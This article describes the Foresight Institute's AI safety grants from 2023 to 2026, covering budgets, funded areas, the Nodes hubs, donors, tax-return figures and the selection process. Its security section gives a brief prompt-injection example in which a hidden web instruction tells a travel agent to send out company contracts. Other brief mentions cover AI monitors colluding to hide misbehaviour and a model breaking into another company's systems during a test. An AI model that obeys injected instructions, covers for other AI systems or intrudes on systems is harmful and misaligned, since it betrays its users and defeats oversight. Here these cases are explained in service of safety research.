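# The Foresight Institute's AI for Science and Safety Grants

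## What the programme is and how it grew, 2023 to 2026

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit in San Francisco that supports research on emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986, when Drexler was arguing for molecular nanotechnology, which means building materials and machines atom by atom. The institute still supports work on nanotechnology, as well as neurotechnology, longevity research, space and secure AI. It works through grants, events, prizes and fellowships, according to its *About* page. The events include short technical workshops and larger gatherings called Vision Weekends. The prizes have included one for computer security and one of $10,000 for the best meme about a hopeful, scientifically grounded future.

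Allison Duettmann, who joined in 2015, was president and chief executive until October 2026 and led the institute's grants. She now sits on its board, according to the Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann* profile, and she helped start the AI safety grants, according to an earlier profile by the institute. Peterson is now interim president. The current staff list has no head of grants, and the institute is hiring programme managers for computing and for community. Foresight's latest call for applications closed in the same month as the handover, so Peterson will be in charge when the institute decides on those applications unless a permanent president arrives soon.

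Since August 2023, Foresight has made grants for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It ran them as the AI Safety Grants Program until late 2025, when it combined the grants with shared offices and computing power under a new name, AI for Science & Safety Nodes.

The programme began as regranting, in which a donor gives money to an intermediary that chooses the projects. The donor benefits from Foresight's contacts and judgement. Foresight can promise only what donors supply, which may partly explain why its announced budget has changed so much. Foresight has often invited applications through a request for proposals (RFP), a published call describing the kinds of project a funder wants.

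Since the programme began, Foresight has assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most tasks, may arrive within a few years, a view known as short timelines. On this view, safety research that takes a decade to produce results comes too late. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) therefore gave priority to projects that could show concrete milestones and results within one to three years. The same rule applied in the autumn of 2026.

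### The rounds and their budgets

| Announced | Scope | Budget per year | Size of grants | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 3 areas | $1–1.2 million | — | Rolling |
| November 2024 | 4 areas | $1.5–2 million | — | Quarterly |
| January 2025 | 4 areas | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 (earlier grants) | Quarterly |
| Spring 2025 | 12 project types in the same 4 areas | About $5 million | — | Quarterly |
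| November 2025 (Nodes) | 7 areas | About $3 million | $10,000–100,000 | Monthly, later quarterly |
| By September 2026 | 3 linked calls | — | $30,000–100,000, more in some cases | 31 October 2026 |

The table lists the budgets Foresight announced, not what it paid out. Most are yearly rates that it replaced in less than a year, so adding them up would give a meaningless total. Its annual tax returns show the amounts paid, which may differ from the announced budgets.

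When it launched the programme in 2023, the Foresight Institute wrote that it had "received funding" for three areas it considered potentially under-explored: neurotechnology and brain emulation, computer security and cryptography, and safe interaction among many AI systems. Applicants could apply at any time and expect an answer within about eight weeks. The programme was small, with a budget that would have covered ten to twelve projects a year at $100,000 each.

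Fifteen months later the Foresight Institute (2024) raised the yearly figure to between $1.5 million and $2 million and added a fourth area, using AI to automate research and forecasting. It replaced rolling applications with four deadlines a year, at the end of March, June, September and December, and kept the eight-week target for decisions.

In January 2025 Foresight raised the programme's funding range to $4.5 to $5.5 million, nearly three times the range from two months before and more than four times the original. It set no minimum or maximum for a single grant and encouraged applicants to request what they thought their project's goals required, whether the budget was moderate or ambitious. Earlier grants had run from $10,000 to over $300,000, so the programme could pay for anything from a few months of one person's time to a small team. Decisions now took eight to twelve weeks. Foresight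 still funded only the four chosen areas, and its list of exclusions included general research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In spring 2025 Foresight kept the budget at about $5 million but tightened the terms. Until then applicants had largely decided what a project in, say, multi-agent safety should look like. Foresight now named twelve types of project it wanted within the four areas, such as open-source AI agents that carry out parts of scientific research, or AI systems that help people negotiate. A proposal that fitted an area but none of the twelve types was still eligible, but had to meet a much higher standard. Foresight advertised these calls in its newsletter on 2 June 2025, four weeks before the next deadline.

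The name changed in November 2025. In a newsletter, *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*, Foresight announced two physical hubs and new rules for all its grants. Priority would go to "AI-first" projects, where AI does the main work, and to applicants who wanted to be active at a hub. The first deadline was 31 December, and applications would then close at the end of every month. Of the seven areas Foresight listed for the new programme, five continued or extended the AI safety work, and the other two were longevity biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology.

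The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page gives the new budget as around $3 million a year, with typical grants of $10,000 to $100,000. The annual figure is better read as a plan than as a record of past funding, despite the wording "We award around $3M in total funding annually", because the page dates from the first half of 2026, when the Nodes had been open for three months at most.

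This is about 40 per cent less than the $5 million of spring 2025, and the cut for AI safety alone was probably deeper. The earlier sum was for four AI safety areas, while the later one also has to cover longevity and nanotechnology, whose applicants need not meet the AI safety criteria. Foresight gives those two fields smaller grants, which limits their share, but it has not published the split. The top of the usual range also fell, from over $300,000 to $100,000, which is enough to fund one researcher for a year in many places but not a laboratory.

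The monthly deadlines were still in force on 20 March 2026, when the Longterm Wiki, an independent reference site, stored a copy of the page in its entry *AI for Science & Safety Nodes Grant Program*. By June, Foresight had returned to quarterly deadlines. It then replaced the open-ended quarterly rounds with a single RFP, which it had posted by 7 September and closed on 31 October.

The latest call, on the Foresight Institute's current *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page, has three parts: computing hardware that individuals or communities own, coordination and accountability between people and AI systems, and AI-driven work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Typical grants run from $30,000 to $100,000, with the lower end tripled and the upper end unchanged, though Foresight will go higher for "the right project". Foresight gave no annual total for the call. It now requires grantees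 to release the code, data and other outputs it funds, whereas earlier in the year it only preferred open-source projects.

Foresight expects its review to take about three months, so decisions should come around the end of January 2027. The October call is still the most recent one on the programme's page.

### What a Node provides

A Node is a shared workplace with a grants programme attached. Applicants can ask for money, desk space or computing power, in any combination, and people without a grant can apply to use the space or the computers for free. Grantees are also invited to events, and Foresight expects each of them to attend one of its workshops in Berlin or San Francisco, with travel paid. These benefits have value too, so the drop from $5 million to $3 million may overstate the drop in total support. It is hard to say by how much, because Foresight has not put a price on the desk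 space and computing power.

Both Nodes officially opened on 1 April 2026. The Berlin Node is in CIC Berlin, a shared office building in the east of the city, next door to Æthos, a hub for start-ups working on responsible AI. Foresight held its San Francisco launch evening at The Fold, a venue on 26th Street.

The best account of daily life in a Node is *a node managers diary april and may*, by Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin Node. It describes a weekly residents' day on which people work side by side, eat lunch together and then show what they are working on. In its first two months the Berlin Node hosted a round table on coding with AI agents, several evening talks on AI, a twelve-hour workshop on building autonomous research agents and the first in-person event of SAIGE, a group that builds up the AI safety field in Germany. AI Safety Berlin, a local group, was about to have nine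 desks in the Æthos space, and a two-day workshop on secure AI was due in July. The diary suggests a busy meeting place, but it is a manager's account of the opening weeks and covers events and contacts more than research.

Computing power was the slowest part to arrive. Before the launch, the Foresight Institute (2026) told visitors to an open evening in Berlin that private machines on the premises were "coming online soon". In the invitation to the Californian launch, *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, Foresight said it was still building the local hardware and looking for a systems administrator to run it. By the autumn it was offering applicants access to "private compute clusters", without saying how large they were. Under the terms from the first half of 2026, Foresight gives eligible projects either a computing budget or access to its own hardware, which is meant especially for work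 where privacy matters.

Foresight wants its own machines because it worries about the concentration of computing power. Most researchers rent computing from large companies, and Foresight says in *I. Local Compute*, the first part of the 2026 call, that five companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It argues that anyone who depends on them risks exposed data, steep price rises or losing access altogether. The institute links this position to its own history, since Peterson coined the term "open source software" in 1998. It concedes that open computing "can be dangerous in some ways" but holds that centralisation has dangers too. A few machines in two offices do little to change how computing power is distributed worldwide, but they could matter to a small team that wants to test a model on sensitive data without sending the data to an outside company.

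Foresight prefers people who will turn up in person because, it says, the value of the Nodes comes from collaboration among peers and from the work that happens between scheduled events. Royes gives a fuller argument in *Today is a big day for Foresight*, starting from the idea of an affordance, a feature of a place that invites some behaviour without forcing it, as two benches that face each other invite conversation. Royes considers physical closeness a very strong affordance. People who share a room overhear one another, read one another's whiteboards and know what everyone else is stuck on, and Royes thinks a video call carries far less of this. Royes, who studied cognitive science, calls the claim an "operating intuition".

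The evidence so far is anecdotal. Royes's main example is a lunch where two visiting researchers from Ocean Protocol, a data-sharing project, happened to join the residents. By the end, the group was discussing whether the Node could host one of the visitors' rigs for measuring brain activity with near-infrared light. The example plausibly shows how shared space helps, but it is a single conversation, and Royes, who reported it, has the job of making such conversations happen.

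The preference may also exclude good applicants. Foresight set out in 2023 to fund neglected work, and there is no obvious reason why the people best placed to do it should live near San Francisco or Berlin, or be able to move there. Through the first half of 2026, Foresight accepted "funding-only" applications, from people who wanted money without a place in a hub, only in exceptional cases. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page still included that rule on 7 September. The current version omits it, though Foresight still strongly prioritises people who will be there in person. Applicants can meet that condition by attending regularly or by coming for a sprint, a concentrated spell of work at either hub. The sprint option makes the condition much easier to meet for someone with a job or family elsewhere.

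Foresight is also trying to solve the problem of distance by adding hubs. It wants a worldwide network of Nodes that share computing power, people and results while each keeps its own character and governance, and it invites other organisations to start them. Suitable teams can get technical advice on computing, a little seed funding and a connection to the wider network. The first partner hub is in Cape Town. Foresight calls it an "xNode" and added it to the programme's page some time after 7 September 2026. Its partner there is the Cape Institute for Safe AI, which trains people in Southern Africa to prepare for the risks of AI. So far the Cape Town hub gives grant applicants less of an advantage than the other two, because the October call's priority for in-person members covered only San Francisco and Berlin.

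## What it funds and the case for each area

Foresight looks for areas where it thinks other funders spend too little. It believes many of them concentrate on aligning AI systems, so it funds work on human abilities, computer security, and how humans and AI systems interact. The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) excluded general alignment research, AI applications in fields such as healthcare, medical research and education, and any project outside AI safety.

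Other funders may have good reasons to stay away from an area. The Foresight Institute acknowledged this risk when it asked for more money on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. It said one of the most likely ways for the programme to fail was that its three original areas would not matter for AI safety, "so that even successful projects have little impact". It also invited research into why any of the three might be a dead end.

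### Neurotechnology

Neurotechnology covers tools that record, alter or model the activity of a nervous system. A brain-computer interface passes signals between a brain and a machine. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. A lo-fi emulation is a cheaper substitute, a model trained on an organism's behaviour and neural recordings to predict what the organism will do.

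The case for emulation is that the human brain is the only general intelligence known to work, and it comes with human values. If engineers copy the way a brain works, the copy should inherit those values, and people should find its reasoning easier to follow than that of an AI trained from scratch. Such minds could do work that would otherwise go to an AI with unknown goals. They would also have human faults, but those are familiar. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* extended the idea to ordinary AI, asking for models fine-tuned to match brain activity and for modules that imitate functions such as empathy. Brain-computer interfaces are instead meant to help people keep up with AI. For example, a system could change an AI's behaviour in response to neural signals from the person supervising it.

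Foresight wants results within one to three years, but human brain emulation is much further away. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had yet recorded the individual signals of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500, in the original map of the worm *C. elegans*, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Even at $1 each, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects for around 2030, the total would be $86 billion.

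In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, one of the report's co-authors, expects a human brain to run on a computer within "the next few decades". The closest attempt so far is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Schons, whom Foresight has funded, first took up emulation mainly to limit the dangers of AI, but is now less certain that it will help because AI is advancing so fast.

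In the invitation to a 2025 workshop, the Foresight Institute argued that AI makes neurotechnology more urgent and also opens faster routes to it. Some evidence supports the claim about faster routes. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, partly because AI can check the traced neurons. But AI helps most with mapping, and the main shortage is of experimental data. Much of that data has to come from living brains, and AI cannot replace the surgery and microscope time needed to collect it. For *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover half of them, and only in immobilised worms.

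The other reply is lo-fi emulation, which Foresight preferred in 2025 to "costly long-term research". It is faster, but it weakens the argument for safety. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original because it has the same internal causes. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. Neural recordings contain more information than a diary, so a lo-fi emulation might do better. But the reason for trusting an emulated person was that it would respond to new situations as the person would, and a model trained to predict familiar behaviour is most likely to go wrong in new situations.

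An article from MIT's McGovern Institute reports that there is no scientific consensus on how closely an emulation must copy a brain to be "good enough". Partial progress also carries a risk, because a method that captures how brains learn would help companies build ordinary AI long before it produced a humanlike mind. Whole-brain emulation looks like a poor bet as a defence against AI that may arrive within a few years. Foresight also asks for cheaper brain maps and better preservation, which are easier to justify because neuroscience and medicine can use them whether or not anyone ever emulates a human.

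### Security and cryptography

Suppose a company lets an AI agent book travel for its staff. The easy way is to give the agent an employee's whole account. An attacker can then hide an instruction on a hotel's web page to send over the company's contracts, and an agent that reads it may obey. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs, so the booking agent can read the calendar and charge one card up to a limit, but it can't open the contracts even if it follows the attacker's instruction.

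On most computers, those limits are enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls how programs use memory and devices. A bug in the kernel could let the agent escape. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that its code does what its specification requires. This is called formal verification. In its January 2025 call, the Foresight Institute listed least privilege and systems inspired by seL4 among the techniques it wanted people to build.

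Cryptography helps where the parties do not trust one another. The travel company may want to know that its agent runs on the model version an auditor approved, while the developer refuses to reveal the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can prove this without disclosing anything else. Multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Foresight hoped that tools like these would let rival AI developers check one another's commitments. The tools are slow on large models, so in its 2025 security call Foresight also asked for work to make them efficient enough for AI. It wanted AI systems that search software for weaknesses too, starting with critical infrastructure such as energy and nuclear plants.

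None of this gives an AI better goals. A proof covers only what the specification covers, and an agent allowed to use a payment card can still waste the money. Companies will also feel pressure to grant wider access, because an agent that can do more is worth more. The argument for limits is that they reduce the damage when alignment fails and also work against human attackers. ARIA (2026), the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, points to a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In that programme, vehicle control systems hardened with formal methods, including those of a manned helicopter, withstood intensive attacks by testers. ARIA adds that the wider goal is "far from a solved problem".

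AI may make machine-checked proofs practical for more critical software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now pays teams to build such software, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. AI that finds weaknesses will help attackers as well as defenders, but Foresight argues that defenders who still work by hand will lose to attackers who use AI. The case for this area is stronger than the case for emulation, because each secured system is useful on its own and the first won't take decades.

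### Cooperation among many agents

Foresight plans for a multipolar scenario, a future in which many AI systems and human groups hold power and none dominates. Aligning each system with its owner would not make such a world safe, since the owners have conflicting aims. Most teams of AI agents still have a single owner, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, but agents with different owners are beginning to interact.

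Economists have names for much of what can go wrong. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests or knows more. For example, an estate agent may prefer a quick sale to a good price. Collusion is secret cooperation that harms others. Two pricing agents might keep prices high, or an AI that monitors another might ignore its misconduct. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help designers find rules that reward honesty. In 2025 the Foresight Institute asked for prototypes, such as AI systems that help people negotiate, and agents that find mutually beneficial deals or detect and punish deception.

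Small experiments may provide little evidence about the systems that matter. A standard experiment uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, even though mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual betrayal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that running such games with current language models cannot provide robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings. It proposes studying particular properties of agents and their effects. Foresight has responded by asking for real-world tests alongside simulations. This addresses the artificial setting, but the tests still use current agents rather than advanced ones.

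*II. Coordination and accountability*, part of the Foresight Institute's October 2026 call, proposes boundaries as a foundation for aligning many agents, an idea it takes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Combining everyone's preferences into a single goal is hard when the agents are very different. Critch suggests they could instead agree on which boundaries to respect, such as a person's skin, a company's private files or a community's border. Boundaries can serve as Schelling points, which are solutions that people settle on without discussion because they stand out, as two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the main clock. Two companies' agents can stay out of each other's files without agreeing on what is valuable. If their negotiations fail, each still has what lies inside its own boundary.

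Respecting boundaries requires much less of agents than sharing values. The approach works best where the boundary is obvious, but many serious disputes are about where the boundary lies or about things that cross it, such as pollution and false information. A much stronger agent may also see no reason to respect a weaker one's boundary. Foresight is asking for projects that formalise and test the idea, which isn't yet developed enough to support much more.

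Foresight concedes that tools for cooperation make collusion and manipulation easier. It wants builders to put safeguards into the cooperation protocols themselves, with agents monitoring and cross-checking one another so that no single party is in control. That could work if the monitors differ enough from the agents they watch. Copies of one model might miss the same problems or hide one another's misbehavior.

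The area is also less neglected than it was in 2023. Google DeepMind's *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) announced a joint call of up to $10 million, more than three times Foresight's yearly budget for all its Node grants. But the terms published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the partners, leave out AI that helps humans cooperate and technical work against the concentration of power. Foresight still funds both, and its small grants are more likely to make a difference there.

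### Automated research and forecasting

The area Foresight added in 2024 covers two kinds of software, research assistants and forecasting systems. The assistants read papers, suggest hypotheses, and design and run experiments. The forecasting systems make continuous predictions about matters such as AI capabilities, regulation and biological threats. Researchers can test a forecasting system by past-casting, which means training a model only on data from before a certain date, having it predict later events, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

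Foresight reasons that human forecasters cannot keep track of every relevant technology, and that people who see a danger coming have more time to prepare. It also expects automated research to speed up work on safety. It particularly wanted tools for evaluating models, for interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and for alignment. This focus fits awkwardly with its 2025 exclusions, which ruled out general alignment research by people even though applicants could get funding to build systems that automate alignment research.

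An assistant that can run experiments on AI safety can usually run experiments on AI capabilities too, since both involve training models and measuring the results. Foresight gave priority to projects that addressed such dual-use risks and included a plan to prevent misuse. It also gave priority to open-source tools, which conflicts with the first preference because a team cannot choose who runs its code once it is published. The better argument for funding these tools is that large AI companies can build their own research assistants, while small safety groups often cannot, so a free tool probably helps the safety groups more. That holds as long as the free tool is no better than what the companies already have, because they would also get any real advance a grantee made in automating research.

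### Local compute, human control and insurance

Local compute, AI hardware that its users own, was a small part of Foresight's security call in 2025 and became a main area in 2026. Part of the case for it is that renting from a few large companies carries risks. Foresight also argues that as AI becomes indispensable for thinking and working, people without access to computing will lose their say in the world, and that owning a machine is the most secure form of access. Independent researchers also need hardware to look for dangers in AI models. Foresight therefore wants a cluster that an ordinary person could install at home, software that runs it without expert help, and a way to recover the cost, perhaps by selling idle time.

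Private hardware also lets people run dangerous models where no provider can see or stop them. Foresight concedes there is a danger without saying what it is. It replies that centralisation is risky too, but this doesn't establish how widely the hardware should be distributed or who should get it. A home cluster is far too small to train a leading model, which limits both the danger and the benefit.

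Under the heading of human empowerment, Foresight asks when people should keep control of a decision and when they should hand it to an AI. It suggests keeping control where this measurably improves the outcome, where it matters in itself (for legitimacy or responsibility, for example), or where giving it up would be irreversible. Elsewhere, insisting on control may waste what AI can offer, or produce "oversight theatre", in which a person signs off on decisions without being able to judge them. Foresight wants evidence, decision rules and tools that detect such oversight. But as AI improves, human control will improve the outcome of fewer decisions. Each handover may also look reversible even when their combined effect is not, so the rules would have to cover that combined effect as well as each decision.

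AI insurance would give developers a financial reason to be careful. If they had to pay for the harm they cause, they would buy cover, and insurers, with their own money at stake, would inspect them and charge the careless ones more. Foresight wants insurance to be a middle layer between self-regulation by companies and abrupt government intervention. It cites two events from summer 2026: an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during a test, and the US Commerce Department put export controls on two models with little notice. The idea has a long history, and Foresight mentions work by the economist Robin Hanson and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil.

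Foresight accepts that the worst disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay, but says there may be plenty of smaller risks to insure. It asks for research on developer mutuals (in which AI companies insure one another), catastrophe bonds (whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens) and liability for near-misses. Insurers would still need a reason to expect customers. Foresight lists "Who pays? Who makes them pay?" among the open questions. Unless something makes developers buy insurance, those most in need of inspection could go without it.

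### From safety to safety and science

Nanotechnology and longevity are in the programme for another reason. The Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science* argues that if the arrival of very capable AI goes well, science may advance extremely fast, and people should be ready to use it. For nanotechnology, Foresight wants AI tools that design and simulate molecular machines, and demonstrations that they can be assembled. It believes the field draws on too many disciplines for universities and is too young for investors. For longevity, it wants ways to replace old tissue with young, and biostasis, which means preserving organs or whole people in a state that doctors can later reverse.

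Foresight needs a reason to spend scarce money on these problems now if AI will soon make them easier. It writes that after a good transition "solving longevity might not be that difficult", but argues that people alive today have to survive until then. This argument is weaker for nanotechnology, where a few years' delay would do less harm and success would bring new dangers. Foresight recognises these dangers and invites proposals for defences against them.

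This is a clear break with the 2025 rules, which excluded medical research and projects outside AI safety. At first, the Foresight Institute offered smaller grants in the new fields and exempted them from the AI safety criteria. In October, it offered the smaller grants for human empowerment and AI insurance, and larger ones for everything else, including longevity and nanotechnology. It had also dropped the exemption, so on paper it now judges a proposal to preserve organs partly by how far it reduces existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), though this is probably a drafting error.

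| Area | 2023 | 2025 | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Emulation only |
| Security and cryptography | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate area |
| Many-agent cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research and forecasting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local compute | No | Within security | Within private AI | Yes |
| Human empowerment, AI insurance | No | No | No | Yes |
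| Nanotechnology, longevity | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The October call also has no headline area for security or forecasting. It still includes some security work, with monitoring and proof techniques under many-agent cooperation and secure hardware under local compute, but it has no similar place for forecasting. Foresight had signaled the change about a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, when it told applicants in the Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* that its focus was shifting and that it would fund only a few exceptional projects.

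The Foresight Institute says that other areas matter too, but that it chose ones it considers "largely neglected" and is especially suited to funding. The claim of neglect is harder to accept for security, now that ARIA and others pay for similar work. It is plausible for forecasting. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, stopped taking applications for AI forecasting projects and announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Judged by neglect, forecasting therefore had a stronger case for Foresight's money in October 2026 than a year earlier.

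## Where the money comes from and how projects are chosen

### The donors

The Foresight Institute can fund neglected areas only if it finds donors who share its view of them. It seems to have relied on one donor at the start. In its Manifund appeal, it mentioned a recurring donation of about $1 million a year for the grants, which would have covered nearly all of the budget it announced in 2023. The donor's name is not public. US charities must report their largest donors on Form 990, their annual tax return, but the published version omits the names.

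On its Nodes page from the first half of 2026, the Foresight Institute thanked later backers of the programme without giving amounts. They were unnamed private funders, two investment firms called Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital, and Protocol Labs, which develops decentralised internet technology. Protocol Labs may have given because the programme increasingly favours the kind of decentralised systems it builds, and there is no evidence that it influenced the choice of projects. However, the Foresight Institute's *Fund the science and technology of the future* page says that people who give $30,000 or more can work with the staff to support projects of their own choosing.

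The best-documented support comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for wealthy donors to make, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $80,000 for Foresight in 2022, $51,000 in 2024 and $175,000 in 2025. The 2026 total is $820,000, nearly five times the 2025 amount, with $769,000 from Tallinn and $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn has also pledged a further $293,000 in matching funds, which depends on Foresight raising money elsewhere. All of it is general support, so Foresight can spend it on salaries or events as well as on AI grants.

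The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, has recommended two grants to the Foresight Institute for work other than the AI safety grants. In 2023 it recommended $290,000 for the Existential Hope and Tech Tree programmes. In July 2026 it recommended another $485,000 to expand Existential Hope, which produces podcasts, videos and other media about desirable futures.

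### The large gift of 2024

Foresight's revenue was $0.5 million in 2020, $3.56 million in 2023 and $9.36 million in 2024, according to *The Foresight Institute*, an entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns. Almost half of the 2024 revenue was a single non-cash gift worth $4,486,088. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a more detailed copy of the 2024 return, does not identify the asset. It was probably not listed shares, because the return has a separate line for those. It may have been cryptocurrency, which Foresight accepts, but this is a guess.

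Over the same year, assets that donors had restricted to certain purposes or periods grew from $412,722 to $4,214,866. About $2.4 million of this was in a new term endowment, a fund whose capital a charity must keep until a date or event the donor has set.

The gift may have paid for Foresight's larger grants budget in 2025. The bottom of the range Foresight announced that January, $4.5 million, was almost exactly the value of the gift. This is an inference from timing and size, since neither the tax return nor the calls for applications connect the two.

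The endowment weakens the inference, because if it came out of the gift, only about $2.1 million of the gift was available to spend soon. Foresight ended 2024 with about $6.5 million in net assets apart from the endowment. A year with $5 million in grants and other costs at their 2024 level would have cost about $7.3 million. Foresight could have afforded one such year with ordinary fundraising, but probably not several in a row, which would help explain the cut in late 2025. Its 2025 tax return should show how much of the larger budget it paid out.

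The gift also left Foresight more dependent on a few people. To remain a public charity, a US nonprofit of this type normally needs at least a third of its support to come from the public. The tax rules count each private donor's gifts towards that share only up to 2 per cent of total support over five years. By that measure, 53 per cent of Foresight's support was public in 2024, down from 76 per cent the year before. Its public charity status is safe, but its grants budget could fall as quickly as it rose if a large donor left.

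### What Foresight has paid out

The Foresight Institute's donation page says that its AI safety grants have awarded $2 million to $5 million a year since August 2023. But its tax returns show only $856,909 in grants across all fields in 2023 and $1,468,345 in 2024, according to Siviq. Foresight may be counting later instalments of multi-year grants, or it may have meant only the more recent years. For most of 2024, its announced plan was to give $1 million to $1.2 million for AI safety, which is consistent with that year's total across all fields.

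Of the 2024 total, $778,845 went to organisations in the United States, $596,000 to recipients abroad, and $93,500 to individuals in the United States. At least $30,000 was not for research, because the return labels two of the grants "general purpose". Grants made up 39 per cent of Foresight's spending that year. Pay and benefits cost another $982,000. Events cost about $548,000 but brought in slightly more.

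In the early days Foresight had far more promising applications than it could fund. It reported in the Manifund appeal that it had given ten projects $440,000 in total, though they could have made good use of $2.4 million. It had also turned down 12 others that it thought deserved support, which had asked for $890,000 to $3.1 million in total. Together the two shortfalls come to roughly $2.9 million to $5.1 million. These figures may be too high, because Foresight was asking for donations when it gave them and applicants rarely understate their needs. But even if the true need was half as large, Foresight's $1 million a year would not have met it.

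Foresight responded by splitting the money into small grants, often giving applicants only the lowest amount they had asked for. The average grant was $44,000, while the average project could have used $240,000. The same money could have funded two of the ten projects almost in full. Small grants are a sensible way to test many unproven ideas, but they are much less useful to a laboratory that needs to hire someone.

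The Foresight Institute asked Manifund's donors for $1 million, which it said would double what it could distribute. It planned to spend 80 per cent on grants and 20 per cent on running the programme, including advisors' fees, checks on grantees and an evaluation of the results. It is unclear whether the appeal raised any money.

Foresight is small compared with several other funders of AI safety. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a single call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, offered around $10 million. Most of its grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, while Foresight's usually reach no more than about $100,000. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and its partners have raised £27 million for alignment research, and it picked its first 60 grantees from more than 800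 applications. This fund supports Foresight's claim that other funders concentrate on alignment. Foresight's money therefore matters most to people whose projects are too small or too unusual for the larger funders.

### From application to payment

Foresight Institute staff first check each proposal submitted to the October 2026 round for fit and quality, then send strong ones to technical advisors. Foresight may follow up with written questions or a short call. Applicants should have an answer about three months after the deadline. Foresight doesn't explain rejections because it gets too many applications to give individual feedback.

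Successful applicants must still pass due diligence. They must declare any connection with Foresight and any bankruptcy or criminal proceedings, and supply tax documents, a project plan and an itemised budget. Foresight pays overheads of up to 10 per cent of direct research costs, so at least $54,500 of a $60,000 grant must go on research. Many universities charge far more than that for overheads, which could make a Foresight grant unattractive to them. Foresight usually pays the whole sum at once. It may pay a larger grant in instalments over several years, with each payment depending on whether the team has met its earlier milestones. Grantees send brief updates on their spending and progress.

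Companies can apply too, but they have to explain why they need a grant. Foresight may publish a project's title and its leader's name unless the grantee asks for privacy.

The question about connections matters because the field is small. At least two of Foresight's listed grantees, Nora Ammann and Lisa Thiergart, are alumni of its fellowship. That is hardly improper, since fellowships are meant to find promising people. Foresight also reported on its 2024 tax return that it made no grants to its officers, large donors, selection committee members or their families. But its published rules do not cover who makes the final decision or what happens when an advisor knows the applicant.

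Foresight judges a proposal by how well it fits the call, how far it could reduce existential risk from AI and how soon it could show results. It prefers teams that automate their work to teams that need a large payroll. It encourages speculative projects that would have a big effect if they succeeded, but also gives priority to strong teams with proven expertise. These preferences often conflict, because some of the most unusual ideas come from newcomers, who have the shortest records. Foresight does not publish how it weighs these criteria, so a newcomer cannot easily judge whether applying is worth the effort.

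### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| | January 2025 | May 2025 | First half of 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical advisors | At least three | Number not stated | Number not stated | Number not stated |
| Contact during review | 15-minute interview | Possible 15-minute interview | Possible questions or short call | Possible questions or short call |
| Time to decision | 8–12 weeks | 8–12 weeks | About two months | About three months |
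| Open source | No general rule | No general rule | Preferred | Required |
| Progress reports | Twice a year | Twice a year | Brief, at regular intervals | Brief, at regular intervals |
| Sharing with Lightcone Commons | No | No | No | If the applicant agrees |

In January 2025 the Foresight Institute committed to sending every proposal that passed the first check to at least three technical advisors, and to interviewing the applicant during their review. Four months later it had dropped the three-advisor minimum and made the interview optional. It may still consult three advisors, but applicants can no longer count on it. This matters most for the speculative work Foresight wants to attract, because experts often disagree about unusual ideas, and if only one advisor reads a proposal, the result depends heavily on who that is.

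### Slow decisions and short timelines

Foresight has made applicants wait longer for a decision, even though it tells them that time is short. When it took rolling applications in 2023, the expected wait was about eight weeks. Someone who just missed the 30 June 2026 deadline had to wait for the October deadline and then for the review, about seven months in all, which is more than half the length of a one-year project. Earlier in 2026, applicants could request fast processing, and Foresight told them that small requests might move faster. The October terms offer neither, although Foresight still describes the grants on its donation page as a way to get money to researchers "quickly".

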